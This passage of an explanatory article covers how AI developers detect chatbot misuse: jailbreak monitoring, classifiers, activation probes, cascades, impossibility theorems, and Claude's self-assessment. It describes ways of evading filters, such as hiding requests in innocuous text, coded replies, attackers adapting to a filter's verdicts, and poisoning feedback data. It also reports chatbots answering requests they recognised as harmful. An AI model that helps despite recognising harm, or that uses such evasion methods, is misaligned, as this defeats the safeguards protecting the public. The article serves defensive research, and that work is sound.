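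1. OpenAI's moderation classifier checks the chatbot's response, and the system keeps the prompt only if the response looks harmful.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt.
3. The system combines the rest of the prompt with ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a test model that normally refuses them.
4. If the responses contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system labels the prompt a jailbreak.

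A universal jailbreak should produce something different for each request, but sometimes the test model ignores the new request and keeps answering the original one. All ten responses may then be harmful, but in the same way. Counting kinds of harm avoids mistaking such a prompt for a universal jailbreak, because the prompt won't reach five kinds of harm.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, active monitoring found 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful response. It found 81.5% of all attempts, but this figure matters less because it includes failed attempts, which produced no harmful response. The moderation classifier caused some of the false positives by labelling harmless conversations with words such as "wound" or "abuse" as harmful.

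It was less accurate than the self-labelling detector on familiar jailbreaks, but much better on two kinds of machine-generated attack that the dataset did not contain. Among the attacks that produced harmful responses, it caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, while the self-labelling detector caught 10% and 14%.

Active monitoring could supply the detector with examples of attacks it would otherwise label as harmless. Piet and colleagues suggest that human analysts confirm new kinds of attack before adding them to the training data, which seems right given the false positives. Using both methods would still leave gaps, because active monitoring is designed for jailbreaks that work with many different requests. Someone who builds an elaborate story around one request, or who asks plainly and happens not to be refused, may get a harmful answer without being flagged.

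### What the old filter never caught

Suppose 1,000 harmful chats pass through a service and the existing filter catches 700. Reviewers read the flagged chats and confirm that these 700 are harmful. Nobody reads the other 300, so they go unlabelled or, worse, enter the training data labelled as harmless.

The developer now tests a new filter on the labelled chats, and it catches 95% of them. But the old filter could already recognise these chats, and the new one may have been trained on similar examples. It might catch only 20% of the chats that the old filter missed.

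| Harmful chats | Number | Caught by the new filter |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter caught them | 700 | 665 (95%) |
| Old filter missed them | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 725 (72.5%) |

The new filter is 72.5% effective, not the 95% it appears to be, and the old one was 70% effective. If the new filter replaced the old one, it would catch 60 chats that the old one missed, but miss 35 that the old one caught. The developer would do better to run both, which would catch 760 chats but also combine both filters' false positives.

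This problem is called selective labelling. A million more labels from the old filter's flags would make the 95% figure more precise but would still miss the 300. To find those, someone has to read chats that the old filter let through.

That takes a lot of reading. If the service handled a million chats, a random 10,000 of those that the filter passed would contain about three harmful ones. A second detector that works differently can narrow the search. Suppose it flags 20,000 of the chats that the filter passed, including 200 of the 300 harmful ones. Reviewers who read a random tenth of the 20,000 will find about 20 harmful chats, each representing ten. The other 100 harmful chats are among the roughly 980,000 that neither detector flagged, and reviewers would have to read about 8,000 of those to find one. The developer should still have some of them read, because otherwise the estimate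 will leave out every harmful chat that both detectors missed.

Selective labelling affects published results too. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. This figure measures agreement with the other classifier and excludes conversations that both miss, so self-assessment could catch well under 78% of all misuse. Self-assessment also found misuse that other methods had missed, which is some evidence that the detectors miss different cases. Developers need that kind of evidence when choosing where to look.

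JailbreaksOverTime has a smaller version of the problem. To clean the WildChat prompts, the researchers sent each one to the model Mistral. They read the roughly 1,200 prompts that produced a response flagged as toxic and found 54 jailbreaks. The other prompts stayed in the dataset labelled benign, including any jailbreaks that Mistral had refused.

### Testers in the training data

Even people who read every flagged conversation may not be able to tell from the text which ones were misuse. Anthropic reviewed many flagged conversations after discovering that its biological-weapons classifiers had not been running on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The company disclosed this in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap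 lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and about 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 go through every message that people had sent in that time and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about nine for every million exchanges. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* gives the same breakdown as The Next Web:

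| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | 63% |
| Deliberate red-teaming by others on the platforms | 378 | 32% |
| Everyone else | 62 | 5% |

Staff read all 62 in the last group and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have been dual-use.

Counting all 1,197 as suspected misuse would have overestimated the number needing an explanation by a factor of 19. Anthropic could sort them because it knew who had been working on what. This would be much harder on a public service, where the company has no record of researchers who test the filter on their own initiative.

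The flagged transcripts could still be useful for training. If a tester asks for something the chatbot should withhold, a filter that judges answers by their content should block the answer, so "harmful" is the right label for training that filter, but it would be the wrong label for training a classifier to find malicious users. In both cases, 95% of the examples would come from people paid or employed to test the system, whose habits may differ from those of real attackers. A developer should record where each example came from and check how well the filter works on the few that did not come from testers.

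Knowing the source of a conversation is also weaker evidence than it looks. The Next Web reports that Anthropic admitted a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's transcripts would have been among the 378. If the 30 transcripts that staff read came from that group, up to about 34 of the 378 could still involve misuse, at the usual 95% confidence level, even though staff found none in those they read. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That may well be right, but how reassuring the review is also depends on what Sonnet 5 flagged, and nobody has reported how much it missed.

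### Poisoned feedback

People can try to change a filter through its training data. A group might report harmless conversations about a subject it dislikes until the filter starts to block them. Others might label harmful answers as fine. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it, so their results don't show whether it would withstand deliberate poisoning.

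Ordinary feedback buttons can cause a milder version of the problem even when nobody plans it. A nurse who gets a refusal to a reasonable question will mark it as a bad answer, and so will someone whose request for a weapon was correctly refused. If the developer treats both complaints as evidence of overblocking, attackers will influence what the filter blocks.

Discounting unreliable users, as Ju and colleagues did, is a sensible defence, but it works less well against new accounts, which have no record, or against someone who first builds a record of honest feedback. A developer can also limit how many examples each account contributes. Before releasing a retrained filter, the developer should compare it with the previous version on examples that trusted people labelled and that user feedback cannot change. Otherwise, a poisoned filter may look fine because its predictions match the poisoned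 labels.

### Consent and privacy

The most useful conversations for training a filter are often ones that users would not want strangers to read. Labellers need examples from both people researching suicide for a novel and people at risk of suicide to learn to tell them apart, and the conversations with people at risk may contain the worst moments of their lives.

Privacy restrictions already limit what outsiders can learn. Piet and colleagues write that the most accurate test would use chatbot companies' traffic, but that data privacy makes this impossible in practice, so they had to reconstruct what jailbreakers were doing from votes on a website.

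Asking for consent affects which conversations a dataset contains. WildChat's contributors agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to a chatbot, and someone planning a serious crime had good reason to go elsewhere. An opt-out can have a similar effect. If 30% of legitimate users and 80% of harmful users refused to let a company train on their chats, a company with 1,000 harmful chats in a million would keep about 200 harmful chats and 699,300 legitimate ones. Harmful chats would appear less than a third as common as they really are, and those left would come from people who did not think to opt out.

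A company could use conversations for safety training even when users have opted out of training, so that people can't withdraw evidence of their own misuse. But most flagged conversations may be innocent, so this would mainly affect people who had done nothing wrong. A company that does this should tell users before they write anything, and let as few people as possible read the text. Removing names helps, but a detailed account of an illness or a family dispute may still identify the user, or a relative or colleague who never used the chatbot or agreed to share their information.

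Deleting conversations soon after labelling them would protect everyone better, but the developer could not relabel them when the rules change and might be unable to investigate a failure. The contractor platforms had kept no record of flags, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what had happened. A company that keeps a small random sample for a fixed period, with strict limits on access, can check what its filter missed without storing everyone's conversations indefinitely.

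## Training a separate classifier to read the conversation

Once a developer has labelled examples, she has to decide how much of each conversation the classifier will read. A classifier that reads only the prompt can block a request before the chatbot starts to answer, which saves computation and ensures that the user never receives half an answer. But it has to predict what the chatbot would write. Suppose the developer wants to withhold instructions for opening padlocks. "How does a padlock work?" might lead to a paragraph about springs and pins or to instructions for opening the lock, and the classifier must treat both cases alike because it reads only the question.

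A classifier that reads only the chatbot's response does not have to predict what the chatbot will say, but it may miss what the response means. If a user describes two ways of opening a padlock and asks which one works, the reply "the second one" breaks the developer's rule, but nobody could tell that from the reply alone.

An exchange classifier reads the response together with the conversation before it, so it can handle both cases. It tends to take more compute, because a model good enough to follow the conversation has to keep checking while the chatbot writes. It also reads one conversation at a time, so it can miss a user who spreads questions over several. Anthropic started with separate classifiers for prompts and responses, later replaced them with an exchange classifier, and has published test results for both designs.

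### Classifiers built from written rules

The original system, which Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes, was meant to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic built it in these steps:

1. The company wrote a list of rules, which it calls a constitution, about what content to allow and what to forbid. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, and recipes for mustard gas are not.
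2. Claude used the rules to write a large number of prompts and responses of every kind on the list.
3. The company varied these examples by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. It trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check responses. The training data also included harmless questions from a contractor, to reduce false positives.
5. In use, the prompt classifier checks what the user sends and the response classifier checks the answer while the chatbot writes it. Either can block the exchange.

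Training a classifier on invented examples suits harms that are rare in real traffic and that few labellers could recognise. When the rules change, the developer can generate new examples and retrain, as Anthropic did when it rewrote Fable 5's biology rules. The classifier still has the usual weakness of relying on invented examples.

Anthropic tested the classifiers by generating 10,000 jailbreak prompts and sending them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that got past the model's own refusals.

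The classifiers needed 23.7% more computation. With them, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations. That is 19 conversations, few enough that the increase could be due to chance. If the increase is real, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse 3,800 more of them.

Anthropic also reports more than 3,000 hours of human testing on an earlier prototype. For two months, 183 people tried to find a single technique that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and a filter that refuses more is harder to get past, so the result may not hold for the later version.

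In February 2025 Anthropic put a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and invited the public to break it. The system withstood these attempts for five days. By the end of the week, four people had obtained detailed answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demo was easier to beat than a real service in two respects. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone who wanted to make a weapon could find that out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

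### Reading the prompt and the response together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in further testing, some attackers got a harmful request past the prompt classifier by hiding it in longer, innocent-looking material. Others had the chatbot answer in coded language that looked harmless to a classifier that had not read the prompt.

Disguises like these also make the chatbot perform worse. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with another. Someone who gets past the filter may therefore receive a poor answer. But the second disguise reduced accuracy much less than the first, which suggests that a better one could reduce it even less.

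Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt before the chatbot replies, then scores the exchange again as each small batch of text arrives. The existing kind of prompt classifier worked well when they gave it the whole exchange, so they did not need a special training method.

To compare the designs, researchers paid people to look for a technique that would make the chatbot answer eight questions about weapons. A language model graded the answers against those of a chatbot without safeguards, using a method from the paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In that method, the grader checks how many of the expected topics an answer covers, whether it uses them correctly and whether it gives concrete steps. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it made the chatbot answer more than five of the eight questions in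 at least half as much detail as the unprotected chatbot.

Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and two in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. Per attempt, that is less than half as many. But two is a small number. If the exchange classifier had been no better than the old pair, one would expect about four discoveries in 226,000 attempts, and testers would have made two or fewer about a fifth of the time by luck. (This treats the attempts as independent, which is generous, since people build on whatever nearly worked.)

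### Checking cheaply before checking carefully

The exchange classifier takes about 50% more compute to run than the pair it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier reads every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more compute. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm leads to a closer check rather than a refusal.

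Suppose the cheap check costs 1 unit and the expensive one costs 20. Using the expensive classifier on everything would cost 20 units per exchange. If the cheap classifier passes on 5.5% of exchanges, the average cost is:

1 + 0.055 × 20 = 2.1 units

The ratio of 20 is invented, but 5.5% is roughly the share that Anthropic's final system passed on during a month of real traffic.

In this example, the initial check uses nearly half of the total compute. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, it used about 77%, because the initial classifier was a third of the size of the second one and passed on only about a tenth of the traffic. Making the second classifier more efficient would have saved little more, so the researchers needed a way to read all the traffic with less compute.

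A cascade also limits detection. If the first classifier passes on 90% of harmful exchanges and the second recognises 95% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Improving the second classifier could not raise that above 90%. A designer should therefore set the first classifier's threshold low and accept the extra computation needed for more second checks.

### Probes that read the chatbot's internal state

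The cheapest check reuses work that the chatbot has already done. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight that it has learned, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

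p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

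Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe must give a score before the response is complete. Two responses might begin with the same history of the padlock, after which one ends and the other explains how to open a padlock without the key. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared history, even though it is harmless.

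Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to prevent this. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not set off the filter. They also gave most weight in training to the places where the probe's harm scores were highest. Training then barely penalizes the probe for scoring the padlock's history as harmless, even if instructions follow, but penalizes it heavily for a high harm score anywhere in a harmless response.

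On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. The probe's scores also matched the classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. This difference is useful because NIST worried that layered filters might all fail on the same input.

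The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The researchers had set both classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, but chemists are presumably rare there, so a filter can meet that target and still refuse too many of their harmless requests.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal state. Google DeepMind uses probes in its chatbot, Gemini, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defence. The two systems differ, and Google's probes read only prompts, but the result is a reason not to assume that attackers can't manipulate the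 internal state.

Kramár and colleagues had more success with long prompts. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging dilutes the evidence. Ten suspicious words make up half of a 20-word prompt but only a thousandth of a 10,000-word one. Training on long prompts would have taken over ten times the resources, so the researchers instead changed the probe to score short stretches of text and use the highest score.

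They also built a cascade that differs slightly from Anthropic's. It uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends only the cases in between to a language model. The language model read less than 10% of the prompts, and the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

A probe may detect malicious prompts better if the chatbot is told to classify the text before the probe reads its internal state. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tested this on kinds of malicious prompt that were not in the probes' training data. Even an instruction to choose between "A" and "B", without saying what the letters meant, helped the probes rank malicious prompts above harmless ones. Naming the actual criterion improved precision when false positives had to be rare. The tests used chat-style prompts,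 so the benefit may not extend to long documents or code.

### What 1,700 hours of red-teaming established

Anthropic's final system puts these parts together. A linear probe reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to an exchange classifier. The decision on those depends on both scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the earlier designs:

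| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

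There is little doubt that the savings in computation are large. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the chatbot.

The refusal figure comes from a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in which the system scored real exchanges without affecting what users received. It flagged 0.05% of them, or 500 in a million. Anthropic's summary calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper reports it as a share of all traffic. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate can be at most about 0.05%. The paper does not say what share of the flags were correct, and that share could be almost anything, because most of the 500 could have come from attackers or from harmless users such as chemistry students.

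Anthropic also describes the final design's refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design for comparison, and their version refused only 0.073%, so the drop from that version is about a third. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. Nobody found a technique that got it to answer all eight questions in even half the detail of an unprotected chatbot. This is a strong result for a system that takes so little compute to run. It does not show that the final system is safer than the other exchange classifiers, because a second high-risk vulnerability would have given it the highest discovery rate of the three.

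The results also don't rule out a universal jailbreak. Paid testers had not found one for the two-classifier cascade either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The tests were also designed to find techniques that work on many questions about weapons, so an attacker who needs only one answer could succeed with a technique that the tests don't count.

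None of this helps if the filter is not running. Cunningham and colleagues found during testing that software bugs could be as useful to an attacker as a jailbreak. The Next Web reported that a wrong setting on Anthropic's contractor platforms affected 133 million exchanges.

### What filters add to a chatbot's own refusals

Anthropic organised the tests of its own system. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside comparison. The researchers ran published jailbreak techniques against six filters from various developers and seven chatbots, none newer than 2024. They used 417 harmful requests, each matched with a harmless one on the same topic. They conclude that nearly every technique can be detected by at least one filter, and that earlier studies overestimated the danger by testing chatbots without filters.

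The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because one of the filters flagged everything. These are the results for plain requests, without any jailbreak:

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3, a general OpenAI model | 99% | 14% |
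| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

The harmless requests in this test were difficult, such as a request for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology, so the filters would probably flag a smaller share of harmless requests in ordinary traffic. But half of the test requests were harmful, and LlamaGuard's 94% precision depends on that share. With the same error rates and only 10 harmful requests in 1,000, it would flag about 10 harmful requests and 59 harmless ones.

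Xin and colleagues' main results do not show how much the filters add to the chatbots' own refusals, because an attempt counts as passing if the filter flags neither the prompt nor the response, even if the chatbot refused to help. With Llama 2, an older model from Meta, some techniques therefore "pass" a filter more often than they succeed with no filter. The researchers suggest that successful attacks on Llama models are harder to spot. A simpler explanation is that these models refuse more often, and a refusal contains nothing for the filter to flag.

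A smaller experiment gives better evidence on this question because it counts only attacks that beat both the chatbot and the filter. One automated technique succeeded against Mistral 7B, a small open model, 97.6% of the time. With OpenAI's moderation classifier in place, the success rate fell to 28.4%. When the researchers let the attacking program use the filter's verdict, the rate rose to 88.3%. The program needed an average of 3.4 rounds, up from 2.0.

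Xin and colleagues take this as evidence that filters meaningfully increase the effort needed to jailbreak a chatbot. That seems generous for automated attackers, since one or two extra rounds take them very little effort. But many people who try to get past a refusal are just curious and don't use software that learns from the filter, so the fall to 28.4% may better describe the filter's effect on them. The experiment used one technique, a weak chatbot and a general-purpose filter, so we can't infer much from either figure about a system like Anthropic's.

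Per example, LlamaGuard took about 0.03 seconds, while o3 took about 7 seconds and cost about one US cent. A developer who wants o3's detection rate would do better to run it on only a small share of the traffic, as a cascade does.

### Can any filter be good enough?

Better training might close many of these gaps, but there are chatbots that no fast prompt filter could make safe. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove this under a standard assumption from cryptography. They start with any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough. They then show that there exist a chatbot and a source of harmful prompts such that, for every filter that runs much faster than the chatbot:

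detection rate − false-positive rate ≈ 0

So a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would catch about 0.1% of the harmful prompts, which is no better than flagging prompts at random.

This resembles the earlier bound based on total variation distance, but that bound applies when burglars and owners write the same things. Here the harmful prompts can differ a great deal from the innocent ones, but a fast filter can't find the difference, even though a filter with unlimited time could.

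The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. They are quick to make, but opening one takes a set amount of computation. Using more computers does not speed this up, because each step needs the result of the one before. Cryptographers have good candidates but have not proved them secure. In the theorem, the chatbot has enough time to open the puzzle, but the filter does not.

The theorem therefore depends on the filter being weaker than the chatbot. Ball and colleagues think this is realistic, because a developer who had an equally powerful filter and trusted it could use it in place of the chatbot. That argument is less convincing for a cascade, which can run a powerful classifier on a few exchanges. But a weaker classifier still chooses those exchanges, and the theorem covers that kind of filter. Sending a small random share of the other exchanges to the powerful classifier would at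 least give it a chance to find what the weaker one misses.

Two further theorems cover filters allowed far more computing time, including practically any that a developer could run. Both assume that the chatbot helps the attacker, either by sharing a secret key with him or by having a public key he can use. The cryptographic assumptions are weaker, but the situation is less common. It would matter most to a company that puts its own filter around a model from a supplier it does not trust. Ball and colleagues also show that letting a filter rewrite prompts, instead of only blocking them, does not remove the problem in general.

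Reading the response gives a filter more information, and the theorem about prompts does not rule out catching a harmful answer once the chatbot has written it. But Ball and colleagues show separately that for every chatbot, there is a second chatbot and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter reading both the prompt and the response can tell the second chatbot's harmful answers from the first one's safe answers. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the chatbot.

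Ball and colleagues point out that a response filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. Instructions for opening a padlock are easier to judge, because a burglar has to understand them to use them, and a competent classifier can usually understand them too. The result is therefore more worrying for advice with hidden consequences than for instructions like these.

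These existence proofs all show that some chatbot defeats every filter of a certain kind, but not that any chatbot on the market does. Ball and colleagues concede that the chatbots in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum network in which attackers used a flaw once thought purely theoretical to steal over $60 million.

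That is a fair warning against promising that a filter will work with any model, however it was built. But a developer can't use it to estimate how often her filter will fail on her own chatbot. She needs red-teaming for that, and a filter that stops most attempts is worth having even if nobody can prove it will stop the rest.

The US government's dispute with Anthropic over Fable 5 in June 2026 raised the question outside mathematics. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* argued that nobody knows how to make a language model unhackable, and that what matters is how serious a breach is and how quickly the company responds. The theorems do not prove this about Fable 5, and the testing record is better evidence for it, since people eventually found universal jailbreaks for both Anthropic's public demo and its first cascade.

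Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from inside the model, because a filter without access to the model's internal workings will not be enough. Probes have some of that access, so the theorems do not directly apply to them, but this is not evidence that probes succeed. Zhang and colleagues detect misuse through self-assessment, which removes the difference in ability between filter and chatbot because the chatbot that held the conversation also judges it.

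## Relying on the chatbot's own judgement

A chatbot can filter itself by refusing to answer, or by judging afterwards, when the developer asks, whether the conversation broke the rules. If it tells a shed owner how to open a padlock, it has missed the chance to refuse, but it might still report that it gave instructions the developer wanted to withhold. Because one model does both jobs, the second check needs no separate model and can draw on the same knowledge as the answer. But whatever misled the model into answering may also distort its judgement of the conversation.

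### How refusal training works

A language model trained only to predict text has not been trained to refuse requests. Developers therefore train it further on requests paired with the responses they want, including refusals of harmful requests. They usually also have people or another model compare several responses to the same request, then train the chatbot to produce the preferred kind more often.

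After this training, how likely the chatbot is to refuse depends on everything in the conversation, not on a list of forbidden topics. The training examples cover a tiny share of the ways people can phrase a request, and the chatbot often generalises to the rest, but not reliably. Uppaal and colleagues found that for about a quarter of dual-use requests, the safety of a model's answer changed with the wording. In a separate result, 86% of the jailbreaks that Anthropic generated for its 2025 test worked on a chatbot with no classifiers protecting it.

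A chatbot's refusals are also hard to adjust because they have no threshold to move, as a classifier does. To make the chatbot refuse slightly less often, a developer has to change its instructions or retrain it, then check that it hasn't got worse at something else.

Chatbots often answer requests they can recognise as harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* compared ways of detecting misuse across 11 categories of harm and three families of jailbreak. It found that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the requests it correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Both models are old, but Uppaal and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in GPT-5.4. One plausible explanation is that developers train chatbots both to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and when these aims conflict, chatbots sometimes help anyway.

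Training the chatbot to refuse more would reduce these failures but cause others. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) proposes judging a response by whether it makes harm more or less likely, and by that standard a refusal can be the wrong answer. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic considers it a failure to decline to engage with someone in crisis, yet a chatbot that declined every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals.

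### Why a second look might help

If a chatbot answers some requests that it can recognise as harmful, asking it afterwards whether they were harmful should catch some of them. At that point it no longer has to help the user, and it can read its answer instead of having to predict what the answer would contain.

Both the model and an exchange classifier have access to the whole conversation, but a large model will probably interpret more of it correctly. Suppose a novelist has spent forty messages on a burglary scene and then asks, "Would that work on the newer kind?" Judging the reply requires working out which method and which lock she means, which a small classifier may fail to do.

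Some evidence suggests that this understanding matters. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* also tested specialised filters on the market. Some caught almost none of the harmful requests when the user asked directly or used an unfamiliar disguise. Asking a general model whether the user's question was harmful worked much better. However, the models judged test questions, not conversations they had just taken part in. The result supports using a capable judge, but it doesn't show that the judge should be the chatbot that gave the answer.

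The main reason to use the same chatbot is that it needs less computation than a separate classifier. As the chatbot processes a conversation, the service stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache. A separate classifier would have to process a 5,000-token conversation from the beginning, but the chatbot can reuse the stored results and process only a short added instruction before writing a brief verdict.

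According to Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a Bangladeshi newspaper report that credits India Today, the check Anthropic now uses takes about ten extra tokens and adds less than 2% to computing costs. The report compares this with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier system and up to 16% for OpenAI's. The 24% figure is out of date, because it roughly matches Anthropic's original classifiers from 2025, and the company says its newer probe-based system adds about 1%. Since asking the chatbot and using probes, the best alternative, both add little to computing costs, the case for asking the chatbot depends on whether it catches things the probes miss.

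### When the same input defeats both checks

Suppose a chatbot answers 20 of every 100 harmful requests and refuses the rest. When it judges the 100 conversations afterwards, it again misses 20. How many get past both checks depends on whether they are the same 20:

share missed by both = share that the chatbot answers × share of those that it also misses as a judge

If a chatbot answers 20 of every 100 bypass attempts and a judge misses a fifth of attempts, the share that gets past both checks depends on whether their mistakes are independent. If they are, the judge misses 4 of the 20 that the chatbot answered, so 4% of attempts get through. If the same inputs defeat both, the second check adds nothing and 20% get through.

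| How the mistakes are related | Missed among the 20 answered | Missed among the 80 refused | Harmful requests that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 16 | 4% |
| Partly shared | 12 | 8 | 12% |
| The same inputs defeat both | 20 | 0 | 20% |

The judge flags 80 of the 100 conversations in every row, so a developer who tested refusals and judgements separately would get the same two results whichever row applied to her system. She would not know whether the two checks together miss 4% or 20%. To find out, she has to test the judge on harmful requests that the chatbot answered.

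The most realistic row depends on why the chatbot answered. If it could recognise the harm but helped anyway, asking it directly about safety may well be enough. If it was misled by a false story, the second check is less promising. For example, a burglar might convince the chatbot that he trains locksmiths, and his story is still in the conversation, and still convincing, when the chatbot judges it.

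O'Shei (2026) argues in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that small moderation models understand less, but are at least isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate. He objects that Anthropic's approach of asking the same model to review the exchange assumes that reflection will break the attacker's framing, and he calls this a circular dependency.

He offers no data, and he overstates how isolated a separate classifier is. An exchange classifier processes the burglar's story too, and the story may mislead it as well. NIST warned about correlated failures in classifiers that were separate from the chatbot. Still, a separate classifier has different training and has not written earlier replies that went along with the story, so it will probably share fewer of the chatbot's mistakes than a second judgement by the chatbot would.

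The impossibility results about weak filters don't apply in the same way to a judge as capable as the chatbot, but such a judge can understand a false story perfectly and still accept it as true. O'Shei expects developers to keep both the chatbot's judgement, for subtle cases that develop over several messages, and fixed controls that its reasoning cannot override.

### How Anthropic's self-assessment works

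Researchers tried self-checking well before Anthropic adopted it. In *Self-Guard*, which first appeared in 2023, Wang and colleagues trained a model to recognise harmful content and then to check its own responses for it. Zhang and colleagues cite this among several earlier projects in which a language model monitors its own behaviour, and apply the idea to misuse by users.

Their method works in these steps:

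1. Claude responds to the user as normal.
2. The system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation.
3. Claude writes a compact assessment. It states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also explains in one sentence what led to the assessment.
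4. Anthropic uses the assessment for monitoring and later review. The user does not see it.

The whole process repeats after every response. (The figure of ten extra tokens presumably describes a typical harmless conversation, since a priority score, a category and a sentence of explanation would hardly fit.)

Business Today reports that self-assessment runs on much of Claude's global traffic and on every Claude model released since Fable 5. It does not block anything by itself, and Anthropic still relies on other safeguards to stop harmful exchanges as they happen. Anthropic says the method collects no additional user data, though the company may keep flagged conversations for investigation.

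Keeping the chatbot's self-assessment secret helps the defender. Xin and colleagues' attacking program succeeded far more often when it could see the filter's verdict. An attacker who can't see the self-assessment can't easily use it to improve his next attempt. He may notice that Anthropic has closed his account, but he learns little from that about which message gave him away.

### What 78% means

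Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment with a stronger classifier, a language model prompted with written instructions about what to flag. On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that this classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The gap between the two detection figures suggests that self-assessment misses mostly less serious cases. If a quarter of the harmful conversations were high-priority, self-assessment would have flagged about 73% of the rest. If half were, it would have flagged 62%. For a company with a limited number of reviewers, missing these cases is better than missing the serious ones.

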